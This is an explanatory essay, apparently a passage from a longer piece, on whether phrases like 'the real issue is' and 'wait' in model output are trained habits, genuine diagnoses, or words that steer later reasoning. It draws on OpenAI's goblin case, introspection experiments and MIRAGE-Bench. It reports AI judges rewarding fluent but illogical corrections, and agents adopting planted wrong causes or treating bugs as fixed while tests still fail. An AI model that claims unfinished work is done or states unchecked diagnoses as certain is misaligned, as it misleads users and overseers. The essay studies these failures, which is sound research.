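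Cybernetic Forests' *It's Not Just X. It's Y* suggests that models may have picked up "it's not X, it's Y" from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In this method, which many developers now use, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers, such as math problems, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct ones. The newsletter's example is two friends trying to remember when they saw a weird dog. It wasn't Thursday, because one of them was out of town, and it wasn't Wednesday, because the party was on Friday. Rejecting wrong answers leads them to the right one, so training that rewards right answers would also reinforce the phrasing used to reject wrong ones.

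Cybernetic Forests presents this as a suspicion and offers no data. The rate of "rather than" did not rise in Tülu 3's final training stage, which uses verifiable rewards, but one small model is weak evidence about the much larger systems that companies sell. If the proposal is right, the contrast formula spread during training because it accompanied correct answers, so the habit would have some connection to solving problems.

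### The goblins

The best-documented case of a verbal habit spreading through a commercial model involves the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit through several versions of the company's models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The models used both words in metaphors. OpenAI was not very concerned until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase.

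Investigators then found that most mentions of "goblin" came from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select and whose instructions asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common per response with it as without it.

The instructions could explain some of that, since they asked for playfulness. OpenAI tested whether training had also contributed by comparing outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

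The reward applied only to training examples with the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions rose in those examples, they rose by nearly the same proportion in examples without the instructions. The formula for preference tuning implies no change in the second group, because those answers earned no extra reward. The habit spread to them because the model uses the same weights for both.

OpenAI describes a loop that can then keep the habit going:

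1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain an unusual word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers put some of those answers into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The next round of training makes the word more likely still.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found the source too late to keep it out of GPT-5.5's training, so it added an instruction against goblins to its coding product, Codex. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data for later models.

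The loop can extend beyond one company's data. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes a concern that new systems will be trained on AI text from the web, which would reinforce their existing quirks. In that case, the contrast formulas that Pew found becoming more common on web pages would enter the next generation's pretraining data.

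### From goblins to diagnoses

The goblin case is strong evidence that a reward can spread a word through a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the questions. OpenAI could inspect the reward, the training outputs and the fine-tuning data, which outside researchers usually can't. The company doesn't report training the same model with and without the reward, so the evidence that the reward caused the spread is circumstantial, though consistent.

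Extending this argument to "the real issue is" requires three more inferences. The first is that some reward favors the phrase. The tests of contrast formulas make this plausible, but no published test has scored replies with and without a diagnostic phrase. The second is that the reward depends on how the phrase sounds, regardless of whether the diagnosis is right. A rater who can't run the user's code may have little else to judge by. The third is that the phrase has spread from questions where it was rewarded to questions where the model has no diagnosis to report. For instance, a model could pick up the phrase from debugging tasks with checkable answers, then use it to explain why two colleagues don't get along.

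A diagnostic phrase also differs from "goblin" in that it is often appropriate. "The root cause is" belongs in many answers to troubleshooting questions, so a high count is weaker evidence of a tic than it is for "goblin", which is out of place in almost any database tutorial. OpenAI's search had the same problem on a small scale, when most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

Peng and colleagues tried to separate the legitimate uses from the unneeded ones. One of their examples is the diagnosis "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O". If the user has said that a faster processor didn't help, the correction answers a question already under discussion. If nobody has mentioned the processor, the model is rejecting an idea it introduced itself. If the answer has already ruled out the processor, the correction is redundant.

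The researchers sorted 307 uses by commercial models in this way. About 46% were useful, 53% were correct but unneeded, and just over 1% were faulty. Of 33 human uses, 64% were useful, but with so few the difference could be chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the uses, and the researchers audited the labels. By this measure, the phrase is a habit in about half its uses and a proper correction in most of the others. A proper correction can still be wrong about the disk, because the labels mainly record whether the context called for a correction.

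### A habit can still carry information

A phrase learned in training can still express a diagnosis. The model also learned to debug code in training, and it could have learned there when to say "the root cause is".

Later stages of training can strengthen the link between the information in a model's activations and its output. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes to test whether models' activations distinguished true negated statements from false ones, such as "Paris is not in Italy" and "Paris is not in France". The probes separated them perfectly in every model. But the base version of OLMo 2 used this information only weakly in its answers, and the base version of Apertus tended to rank the statements the wrong way around. Later training corrected both models' answers. It could in principle also teach a model to use "the real issue is" when its activations contain a diagnosis,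 although the study didn't examine such phrases.

The formula for preference tuning shows how much the phrase's likelihood ratio depends on when training rewards the phrase. The table starts from the earlier example, where the ratio was 6, and applies the formula separately to questions where the model has isolated the cause and questions where it hasn't, again with β at 0.1.

| Extra reward for the phrase | Rate when the cause is isolated | Rate when it is not | Likelihood ratio |
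|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| 0.2 in both cases | 32% | 7% | 4.6 |
| 0.4 in both cases | 78% | 36% | 2.2 |
| 0.2 only when the cause is isolated | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| 0.2 only when it is not | 6% | 7% | 0.9 |

Rewarding the phrase whether or not the diagnosis is right makes it much more common but weakens it only gradually as a signal. In the second row, the phrase has become a noticeable habit, yet it is still 4.6 times as likely to appear when the model has isolated the cause as when it hasn't. It becomes nearly useless as a signal only when the reward is large enough to put it in most replies, both with and without a correct diagnosis. If raters reward the phrase only when the diagnosis is right, the same training makes it far more informative. The last row could arise if raters can't check the answer and prefer a definite reply to an honest "I'm not sure".

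The closest evidence on which row applies comes from the study by Peng and colleagues, in which two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, compared answers containing the formula with versions that kept only the Y part. Sonnet clearly preferred the formula, and GPT-6.1-sol slightly preferred it. Neither judge's preference was detectably stronger when the context called for a correction than when it didn't. One answer claimed that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was "not because he finally won", an idea nobody had raised. One judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

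Training on such judgments would resemble the rows with the same reward in both cases, so it would weaken the phrase as a signal without eliminating it. But a judge who ignores whether a correction is called for might still notice whether the model has found the cause, especially if a wrong diagnosis undermines the rest of the answer.

Researchers could test whether the phrase is empty by writing two versions of each troubleshooting question. One version would include the decisive clue, such as a log showing 400 database queries for a single page. The other would replace it with an irrelevant log entry of the same length. After confirming that the model finds the cause far more often with the clue, they would compare how often the phrase appears in the two sets of replies. If the rates were nearly equal, the phrase would be empty for that model and that kind of question.

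The test would need many replies, because a small sample can hide a weak signal. With 400 replies to each version and a phrase that appears in about 30% of them, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 6 percentage points. A phrase that appears in 36% of replies to one version and 30% of replies to the other, a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would be hard to tell from one that carries no information.

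A similar comparison could show whether the reward for using the phrase depends on the diagnosis being right. Researchers would write each reply in four forms, with the right or the wrong cause and with or without the phrase, and have a reward model score them all. If the phrase raised the score of a wrong diagnosis as much as that of a right one, the reward for using it would not depend on accuracy.

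Peng and colleagues propose testing where the habit comes from by training copies of one model in the same way on preference data that differs only in the formula. Researchers could run the same experiment with "the real issue is" and give each copy both versions of the troubleshooting questions, to measure how training changes the signal. Rewarding only the sound of the phrase should make it more common both with and without the clue and move the likelihood ratio toward 1, while rewarding correct diagnoses should make it more common mainly when the clue is present.

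## The view that the phrase reports a diagnosis the model has made

According to the diagnosis view, a model that says "the real issue is" can be using a stock phrase and also reporting what it found, as a mechanic does when he points at a split hose and says "there's your problem."

This view has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the model infers that "the real issue is the database" from evidence in the text, such as the user's code, a log, or its own earlier reasoning. In the strong version, the model can also read its own internal state and uses the phrase to report what it finds. "I see the problem" suggests the strong version because it makes a claim about the model as well as the web page.

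### Diagnosis from evidence in the text

Suppose a coding agent investigates the ten-second web page. Before measuring anything, it would reasonably put the chance that the images are to blame at 40%, an overloaded server at 30%, the database at 20%, and something else at 10%. (These figures are invented.) The agent times the images, which load in 0.4 seconds, and finds the server's processor almost idle. That leaves the database and "something else" at odds of 20:10, or 2:1, so the database is about 67% likely to be the cause. The agent opens a log and finds 400 queries of 23 milliseconds each, which add up to 9.2 of the ten seconds. If such a log is 20 times as likely when the database is the cause as when something else is, the odds rise to 40:1, which makes the database about 98% likely.

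If the agent now writes "the real issue is the database", it is reporting a diagnosis. It doesn't need to know about its own activations to do this, because another model or the user could reach the same conclusion from the same measurements. But if the agent had written the phrase before opening the log, it would have been wrong one time in three, because ruling out two possible causes proves the third only if there are no others.

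The weak version also covers a model that reads the code and works out the cause in its activations, without writing down any steps. The evidence is still in the text the model read. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model judging whether a review is positive also gets its answer from its internal state, and nobody calls that introspection. A model can use its internal state to answer a question without observing that state.

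Stock wording is no argument against the weak version, because human experts routinely use it to report real findings. Radiologists write "no acute abnormality" in report after report, an example of what linguists call *formulaic language*, or ready-made sequences of words. Chess players announce every mate with the same word. Set phrases save effort, and colleagues know what they mean.

Such phrases are trustworthy because misusing them has consequences. An opponent will reject a false "checkmate" at once, and a radiologist who doesn't look at the scans will eventually miss a tumor. Training might similarly penalize a model for naming the wrong cause if the problems have checkable answers, but it might not if it relies on the judgments of raters who can't run the code.

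### Why a good self-description proves little

The strong version is much harder to establish. In the Indian newspaper Mint, the technology columnist Mala Bhargava describes asking ChatGPT why it uses "quiet" so often. ChatGPT replied that the cause was "not attachment to a specific word but a gravitational pull" toward words that set a reflective mood, and that language models favor responses that feel thoughtful and unthreatening. This diagnosis, itself phrased as a contrast, may be right, but nothing in the exchange could verify it. OpenAI had to audit its rewards to explain the goblins, whereas ChatGPT could have put its answer together from what people have written about language models.

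The main objection to the strong version is that a model can describe itself correctly by this sort of inference, without any access to its own state. Philosophers call the special way people know their own minds *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice in yourself without watching your own behavior. A model would have privileged access if its reports about itself depended on internal information that an outside observer doesn't have.

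A model that seems to have privileged access to its own state can turn out to be just reading its own output. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could identify its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choice is, after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts that when Song and colleagues then asked a model for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting was. It was judging by the style of the sentence, which anyone could read.

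One way to rule out such inference is to give an outside observer the same information and test whether the model still describes itself more accurately. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on records of the first model's behavior. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the second model did. General knowledge about language models can't easily explain that gap, because such knowledge was available to both models.

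Other comparisons have found no such advantage. Song and colleagues compared what models say about whether a sentence is grammatical with the probabilities they assign to sentences. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models', once the researchers accounted for how similar the models were. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about their own behavior and about each other's. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself.

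*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found evidence of privileged access. A model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behavior better than explanations by models from other families, even when the other models were stronger. Some of that advantage could come from the model seeing its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one, also had it. These tests use different tasks, and only some of them train the models, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that any privileged access is patchy. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which covers twelve models and nine benchmarks, concludes that what language models say about themselves is generic.

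Even a real advantage may have little to do with self-observation. Singh and colleagues note that Binder's model could have succeeded by simulating its response to the hypothetical situation and reporting the result. Developers could also teach a model facts about itself. The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models so that their descriptions of their own behavior match what they do. That would make the descriptions more useful, but a model could learn them the same way it learns other facts.

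### Planting a thought

A more direct test is to change the model's internal state and see whether the model reports the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with a method called *concept injection*. Anthropic, where Lindsey works, first announced the results in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). The main experiment has four steps:

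1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average for other words, which leaves a pattern that stands for "bread".
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. On some trials, add the "bread" pattern to the activations while the model processes the question and replies.
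4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning bread, and names the concept correctly.

The prompt is the same whether or not there is an injection, so the model can't use general knowledge to work out which kind of trial it is in. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials. The publicly released Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. The true rate of false reports is therefore probably below 3%, which makes a report at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without one. The absence of a report is much weaker evidence. If half of all trials include an injection, a reply without a correct report lowers the chance that there was an injection only from 50% to 44%.

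Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations. The injected patterns might just make the model say yes, so he injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. The model didn't say yes any more often. The model might also claim a detection just to talk about bread, so he invited it to discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%.

The requirement that the report come first excludes cases where the model infers the injection from its own output. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, then described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", wrote "wait, that's odd", and correctly reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. The correction marker accompanied a real discovery, but the evidence was a word the model had just written. The trial supports the weak version and shows how easily someone could mistake that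 version for the strong one.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a model admitting a mistake. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" pattern into the activations preceding the word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the visible text. The experiment also shows how such a report can be wrong, because the model had not chosen to write "bread" in either case.

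In these experiments, the model is told what to look for, whereas a user who asks about a slow page doesn't mention internal states. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. Only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognized the concept. When a model writes "I see the problem" unprompted, it may rarely be using whatever ability the main experiment reveals.

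### Noticing that something is wrong, and naming it

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that at least five groups took up Lindsey's question within months. Two of the follow-ups show that models often detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). Macar and colleagues studied mainly Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

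| Model | Reports an injection | Reports it and names the concept | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The Qwen and Llama figures come from each model's best layer for that column and leave out incoherent replies, so they are somewhat high. The last row gives Gemma's results after Macar and colleagues suppressed the activity that leads it to refuse requests. They suspect that training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which would also hide some real detections.

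When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Even the correct names may not come from introspection, because injecting "bread" also pushes a model to say "bread". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen named the concept far less often. They conclude that models detect that something is unusual, then guess what it is by other means. In one variation, they had the model say the concept's name before the question, which improved its naming much more than its detection.

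Macar and colleagues found the same division inside Gemma. Some features promote "no" as the default answer, and an injection triggers other features that suppress them. Naming the concept relies mostly on different mechanisms in later layers.

A similar division could exist in debugging, although these experiments don't test it. A model might have good internal grounds for writing "wait, something's wrong", but then name the most common cause or the one the user just suggested. Its statement that something is wrong would then deserve more trust than the diagnosis that follows.

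Macar and colleagues also complicate the habit view. They tested OLMo, an open model, after each stage of its training. After supervised fine-tuning, it reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were. It first distinguished the two cases after DPO, the form of preference tuning that made the Mandarin contrast formula more common in two model families. This did not require training data on any particular subject. The same kind of training can therefore strengthen a verbal habit and tie a model's words more closely to its internal state.

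### Sensing a disturbance without looking inward

A model might answer "yes, I detect an injected thought" just because something about its situation is unusual. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had roughly reproduced Lindsey's pattern on ordinary trials, but they often reported injected thoughts on these trials as well. When the researchers asked them to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither".

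Lederman and Mahowald found that at one of the settings where Qwen detected injections well, it also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of the injection trials. It reported injections more often than it made this claim, so a general tendency to answer yes explains only part of the result. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that process images often reported an injected concept as something visible in the picture.

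*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives some evidence that models don't pick out just any oddity. The study injected a concept at one of ten tokens and tested whether models could identify the right token. Accuracy was low when the concept's name was written there in plain text instead of injected, and below chance when a random pattern of the same size was injected. But the test used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* also warns that two patterns of equal size can disrupt a model's processing to different degrees, so a random pattern is an imperfect control.

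Behavior alone may never settle whether a model is observing itself. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could be highly reliable without representing anything about the model's thoughts. Philosophers have good reason to care about that difference, but it matters less to a reader deciding how much to trust a phrase. If a simple internal alarm made a model write "wait" mainly when its reasoning had gone wrong, the word would be a very good sign of an error. The reader would have to worry about false alarms, such as the strange but harmless prompts that Llama and Qwen wrongly reported as injections.

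### What a model is ready to say

Injection experiments use artificial thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words in the course of its ordinary work. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, they introduce a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. It uses an average over a thousand prompts:

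J = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. J measures how a small change in h tends to change h_final. Multiplying the current activations by J, then applying the model's usual final step, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activations would, on average, lead the model to say.

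To test whether the lens finds what models report, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the patterns for many concepts into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical pattern's variance. Yet swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest, with both changes scaled to the same size.

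Models also rely on information that this readable part doesn't control. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French" in this part, the model labeled a Spanish passage as French but continued it in fluent Spanish. It could still detect when a sentence in another language interrupted the passage. A model describing its own processing may therefore honestly report what the lens can read but leave out much of what produced the answer.

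Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports the finding closest to debugging. When Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the lens showed "ERROR". The model had registered a fault before writing anything about it, as the diagnosis view requires. But "ERROR" doesn't identify the fault, and the basic lens, which can show only single tokens, would have trouble with a cause such as "the page queries the database once per item". The researchers don't report whether "ERROR" makes a model more likely to write "I see the problem".

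A model can also register an objection without voicing it. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The lens showed "BUT" immediately afterward, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When the researchers instead started its reply with a factual error or with a choice that clearly didn't suit the person described, it corrected the reply or stopped writing in nearly all cases. A wrong diagnosis of a slow page is a factual error, so a model that registers one may be fairly likely to say so.

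## The view that the phrase shapes the reasoning that follows it

The shaping view is that once a model has written "the real issue is", those words affect the rest of the reply, whatever led to them. The habit view and the diagnosis view instead concern what led to the phrase, either training or the model's work on the problem.

### Text as working memory

Levy and colleagues compare a model's text to notes on a whiteboard and conclude that changing the words changes the process that follows. They also point out that different computations can produce the same words. A model that is 98% sure the database is at fault after reading a log and a model that is 45% sure after reading one complaint can both write "the real issue is the database".

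*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that people shouldn't read a model's reasoning text as thought. It criticizes, among other things, the "aha moment" that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its R1 model, which wrote "aha" partway through a solution as if it had suddenly understood something. A person who says "aha" is reporting a change that has already happened in her head. But the paper argues that the model's next computation differs from the previous one only because the text is one token longer.

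A single token can make a big difference, as "not" does in a sentence, so their argument is compatible with the view that the phrase shapes the reasoning after it. It is less convincing as proof that nothing happened before the word, because a model's activations can reflect a fault before it writes anything, as Anthropic's researchers found when Claude read code with a bug.

The same group's experiments suggest that text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. They trained models to solve mazes by writing out the steps of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, followed by the path. They checked the steps exactly with a program and found only a loose link between valid steps and correct paths. They then trained models on steps swapped between mazes, so that each path followed the steps for a different maze. Accuracy stayed high and dipped only when the training data mixed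 correct and swapped steps. They suspect that the model needs a consistent pattern more than meaningful steps.

They propose, as a speculation, that reasoning text is something the model adds to its own prompt. If T is the task and A is the added text, A is useful whenever

P(correct answer given T + A) > P(correct answer given T)

Nothing in this condition requires A to make sense to a reader, or "wait" to report a real doubt.

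Mazes are very different from English explanations, though. Levy and colleagues say that training on so much ordinary language may make it easier for a model to use words in their usual sense than as a private code. If so, "the real issue is" should influence the rest of the reply in line with its usual meaning.

### From "the" to a single cause

"The real issue" presupposes that one issue matters more than the others, so "the database, or possibly the server" would sound odd after it. A model that has learned to predict human text should therefore be likely to name a single cause. "One possible cause is" leaves room for a second. "Wait" has the opposite effect to "the real issue", because people usually follow it with an objection or a new idea.

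Suppose a model reads a complaint about a slow page and estimates a 45% chance that the cause is the database, 35% that it is an overloaded server, and 20% that it is a slow advertising script. If it picks the most likely cause and states it as certain, it will be wrong 55% of the time. Choosing tokens partly at random can make this worse. If the model names each cause as often as its estimated probability, it will be right only 36.5% of the time (0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20²).

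A reply that listed all three causes in order would also put the wrong one first in 55 cases out of 100, but the user would find the right one further down. The phrase can do harm without making the model's first guess any worse, because it can leave the user without a second guess or any warning that she might need one.

The model may also become more committed to its diagnosis as it writes. Once it has named the database, it goes on to explain how to combine the queries, and each sentence about the fix makes it less natural to return to the server as the cause. The user's complaint is still in the text, so the model could in principle use it to work out again that the server was nearly as likely, but little in the reply prompts it to do so.

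The text can influence the reader too. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who couldn't check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one if they also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it.

This argument about "the" concerns how language works, and the closest experiments test other wording. Some block or replace correction markers, and others give the model a wrong cause and observe what it does next.

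### Blocking and replacing "wait"

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, stopped models from writing 17 words common in reasoning text, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "maybe". They lowered each word's score as a possible next token so far that the model almost never chose it. The table shows accuracy on three sets of problems from American math competitions, before and after the block.

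| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

The reasoning became shorter in every case, but accuracy rose in some and fell in others. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so with five runs a change of 2 percentage points is three answers out of 150. The scoring may also have favored the block slightly, because a model that reached the length limit before it finished reasoning got no credit.

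Prompting the models to skip their reasoning lowered accuracy far more than blocking the words did. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7% to 40.0%, although it also had a lower length limit in that test. The reasoning as a whole clearly helped these models, while the blocked words seem mainly to have made it longer.

The models could still check and correct their work without these words. With the words blocked, Qwen3-32B identified a false solution to an equation in one problem, discarded it, and tested its final answer. When the words were allowed, it had gone through essentially the same algebra five times. The experiment can't isolate the effect of "wait", because it also blocked everyday words such as "but", "however" and "check".

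The block did more harm elsewhere. On questions about images, accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by as much as 7.25 points. Three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by *distillation* (training on another model's output), lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues think distilled models depend on the markers to keep their reasoning coherent. These results are good evidence for the shaping view because they suggest that some models need the word to make the check. But the distilled models were also smaller than the Qwen3 model that performed well under the block, so their size could partly explain the drop.

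Researchers have also improved accuracy by doing the reverse, inserting "wait" to trigger another check. In *Aha-Flow Distillation*, Wang and Peng (2026) instead changed the wording that a model learned from. They instructed another model to rewrite reasoning texts while keeping every calculation, dead end and correction. For example, "Wait, actually the formula is" became "I'm correcting myself: the formula is".

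They used these texts in *self-distillation*, where a model (the student) attempts a problem and a fixed copy of it acts as the teacher. The teacher is also given a reference text, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token toward the teacher's. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results afterward on two math competitions.

| Reference text shown to the teacher | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
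| Reasoning with correction markers | 59.2% |
| Half with correction markers, half reworded | 59.5% |
| The same mixture, with an instruction matched to each style | 60.1% |
| Short solutions | 60.8% |
| Half short solutions, half reworded, with matched instructions | 61.3% |

With 30 problems in each competition and 12 attempts at each problem, the difference between the first two rows is about two answers out of 720. The 60.1% is also uncertain, because the two competition scores given for that row average about 60.6%. Wang and Peng report no error bars, so all the differences between neighboring rows could be due to chance.

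The rewording seems to have done no harm, so there may be nothing special about learning from the word "wait". However, the reworded texts still announced each correction. To test whether the announcement matters, researchers would have to keep the corrections and remove every phrase that introduces them.

### Planting a wrong cause

*MIRAGE-Bench* uses misleading hints to test what a model does when the text already names a cause. The researchers chose real software bugs that at least three of five models had managed to fix, so the bugs weren't too hard. For each bug, the model o4-mini wrote two or three professional-sounding sentences that blamed the wrong cause, and the researchers added them to the bug report. A coding agent then investigated until it had enough information to act. The researchers stopped the record at that point, gave it to each model they were testing, and asked for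 the next step.

The judge, also o4-mini, gave 0 points if the model adopted the wrong cause, 1 if it was partly influenced or unsure, and 2 if it resisted the hint or moved toward the right fix. *MIRAGE-Bench* reports only the share of zeros and the average score. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, counting a score of 1 as half.

| Model | Adopted the wrong cause | Half-adopted it | Rejected it |
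|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 38% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 23% | 28% |

These shares are approximate, since the judge's labels matched human labels only about 76% of the time in a check across all the benchmark's tests. Half-adopting a cause isn't always a fault. In one example, the agent only looked up the function named in the hint, which is a reasonable way to check it. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

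One of the cases that led to this test shows how a wrong diagnosis can end up in the code. A user reported that a function for scoring predictions averaged over too many labels whenever the user's list of labels included 0. In fact, the function ignored the entire list. The agent accepted the user's explanation and wrote a special rule for label 0, which complicated the code unnecessarily and left the real bug in place.

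A planted hint comes from the user, and a model has some reason to trust what a user reports. It may treat its own statements differently, so these shares don't measure how often "the real issue is" makes a model stick to its own guess. Another test in *MIRAGE-Bench* comes closer to measuring this. The record showed an agent editing the code and then running a test that still showed the bug. GPT-4o treated the bug as fixed, or stopped working on it, in 31% of these cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 19%. GPT-4o's figure may be too high, because *MIRAGE-Bench* selected cases in which that model had already made this mistake.

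### Taking back a wrong cause

Naming the wrong cause does less damage if the model can later correct itself. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known early source of doubt that models can. Wang and Peng cite it for the finding that models are often unreliable at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as a test result. If so, a model that has named the wrong cause can't be counted on to fix the mistake just by rechecking its reasoning.

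Since then, R1 and many later models have learned through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Wang and Peng note that this can lead models to backtrack and re-evaluate their work. These models get a lot of outside feedback during training, though they still get none while answering a user.

Researchers still dispute how much these corrections help. Wang and Peng cite one study in which most of the important steps in reasoning text were not self-corrections. They cite another in which weaker models changed strategy too often and abandoned promising lines of work, so a model can write "wait" too often as well as too rarely.

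A coding agent can also check its diagnosis by running something. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt such actions from their argument, since a command to time the database has to mean something outside the model. If the agent blames the database and then finds that the queries take only 0.2 of the ten seconds, the text now contains a measurement that contradicts the diagnosis. The agent can then find the mistake without having to reread its own words, though it may still fail to revise its first hypothesis.

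### How the shaping view fits with the other two

The shaping view is compatible with the habit view's account of where the phrases come from. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that human-sounding reasoning text may imitate routines found in human writing. A model could write "the real issue is" out of habit and then have to name a single cause to finish the sentence. The two views conflict only if the habit view also holds that the phrase has no effect on what follows. In that case, removing the phrase should leave the diagnosis and any alternatives unchanged. If the phrase does shape the reply, removing it should bring back some of the causes the model would otherwise have dropped.

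The shaping view is also compatible with the diagnosis view when the model has already settled on a cause. An agent that is 98% sure after reading the log can report its finding with "the real issue is", and the phrase can then keep the rest of the reply focused on the database. The views conflict when the model hasn't settled on a cause. Under the diagnosis view, the model chooses a cause before writing the phrase, but the shaping view allows that writing the phrase can force the choice. In that case, a probe applied just before the phrase might show the model only slightly favoring the database over the server.

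Researchers could test this by stopping a model just before it names the cause of a problem, then having it continue the reply many times from each of three openings: "the real issue is", "possible causes include" and a neutral "I think". If the cause is already determined at that point, the model should put the same one first, such as the database, after all three openings. If the phrase forces the choice, continuations from "I think" should often mention another possible cause as well, such as the server, while those from "the real issue is" should rarely do so.

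## Whether words of correction coincide with a change in the model's internal answer

Suppose a model is answering a multiple-choice question and writes "wait, that's wrong". If the words reflect a real change of mind, the option it favors should change around then, or it should at least have been unsure. If the model was certain of option B both before and after "wait", the word was probably a habit. Several research groups have tested this by measuring which answer a model favors at each point in its chain of thought and comparing that with what it writes.

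### Finding the favored answer

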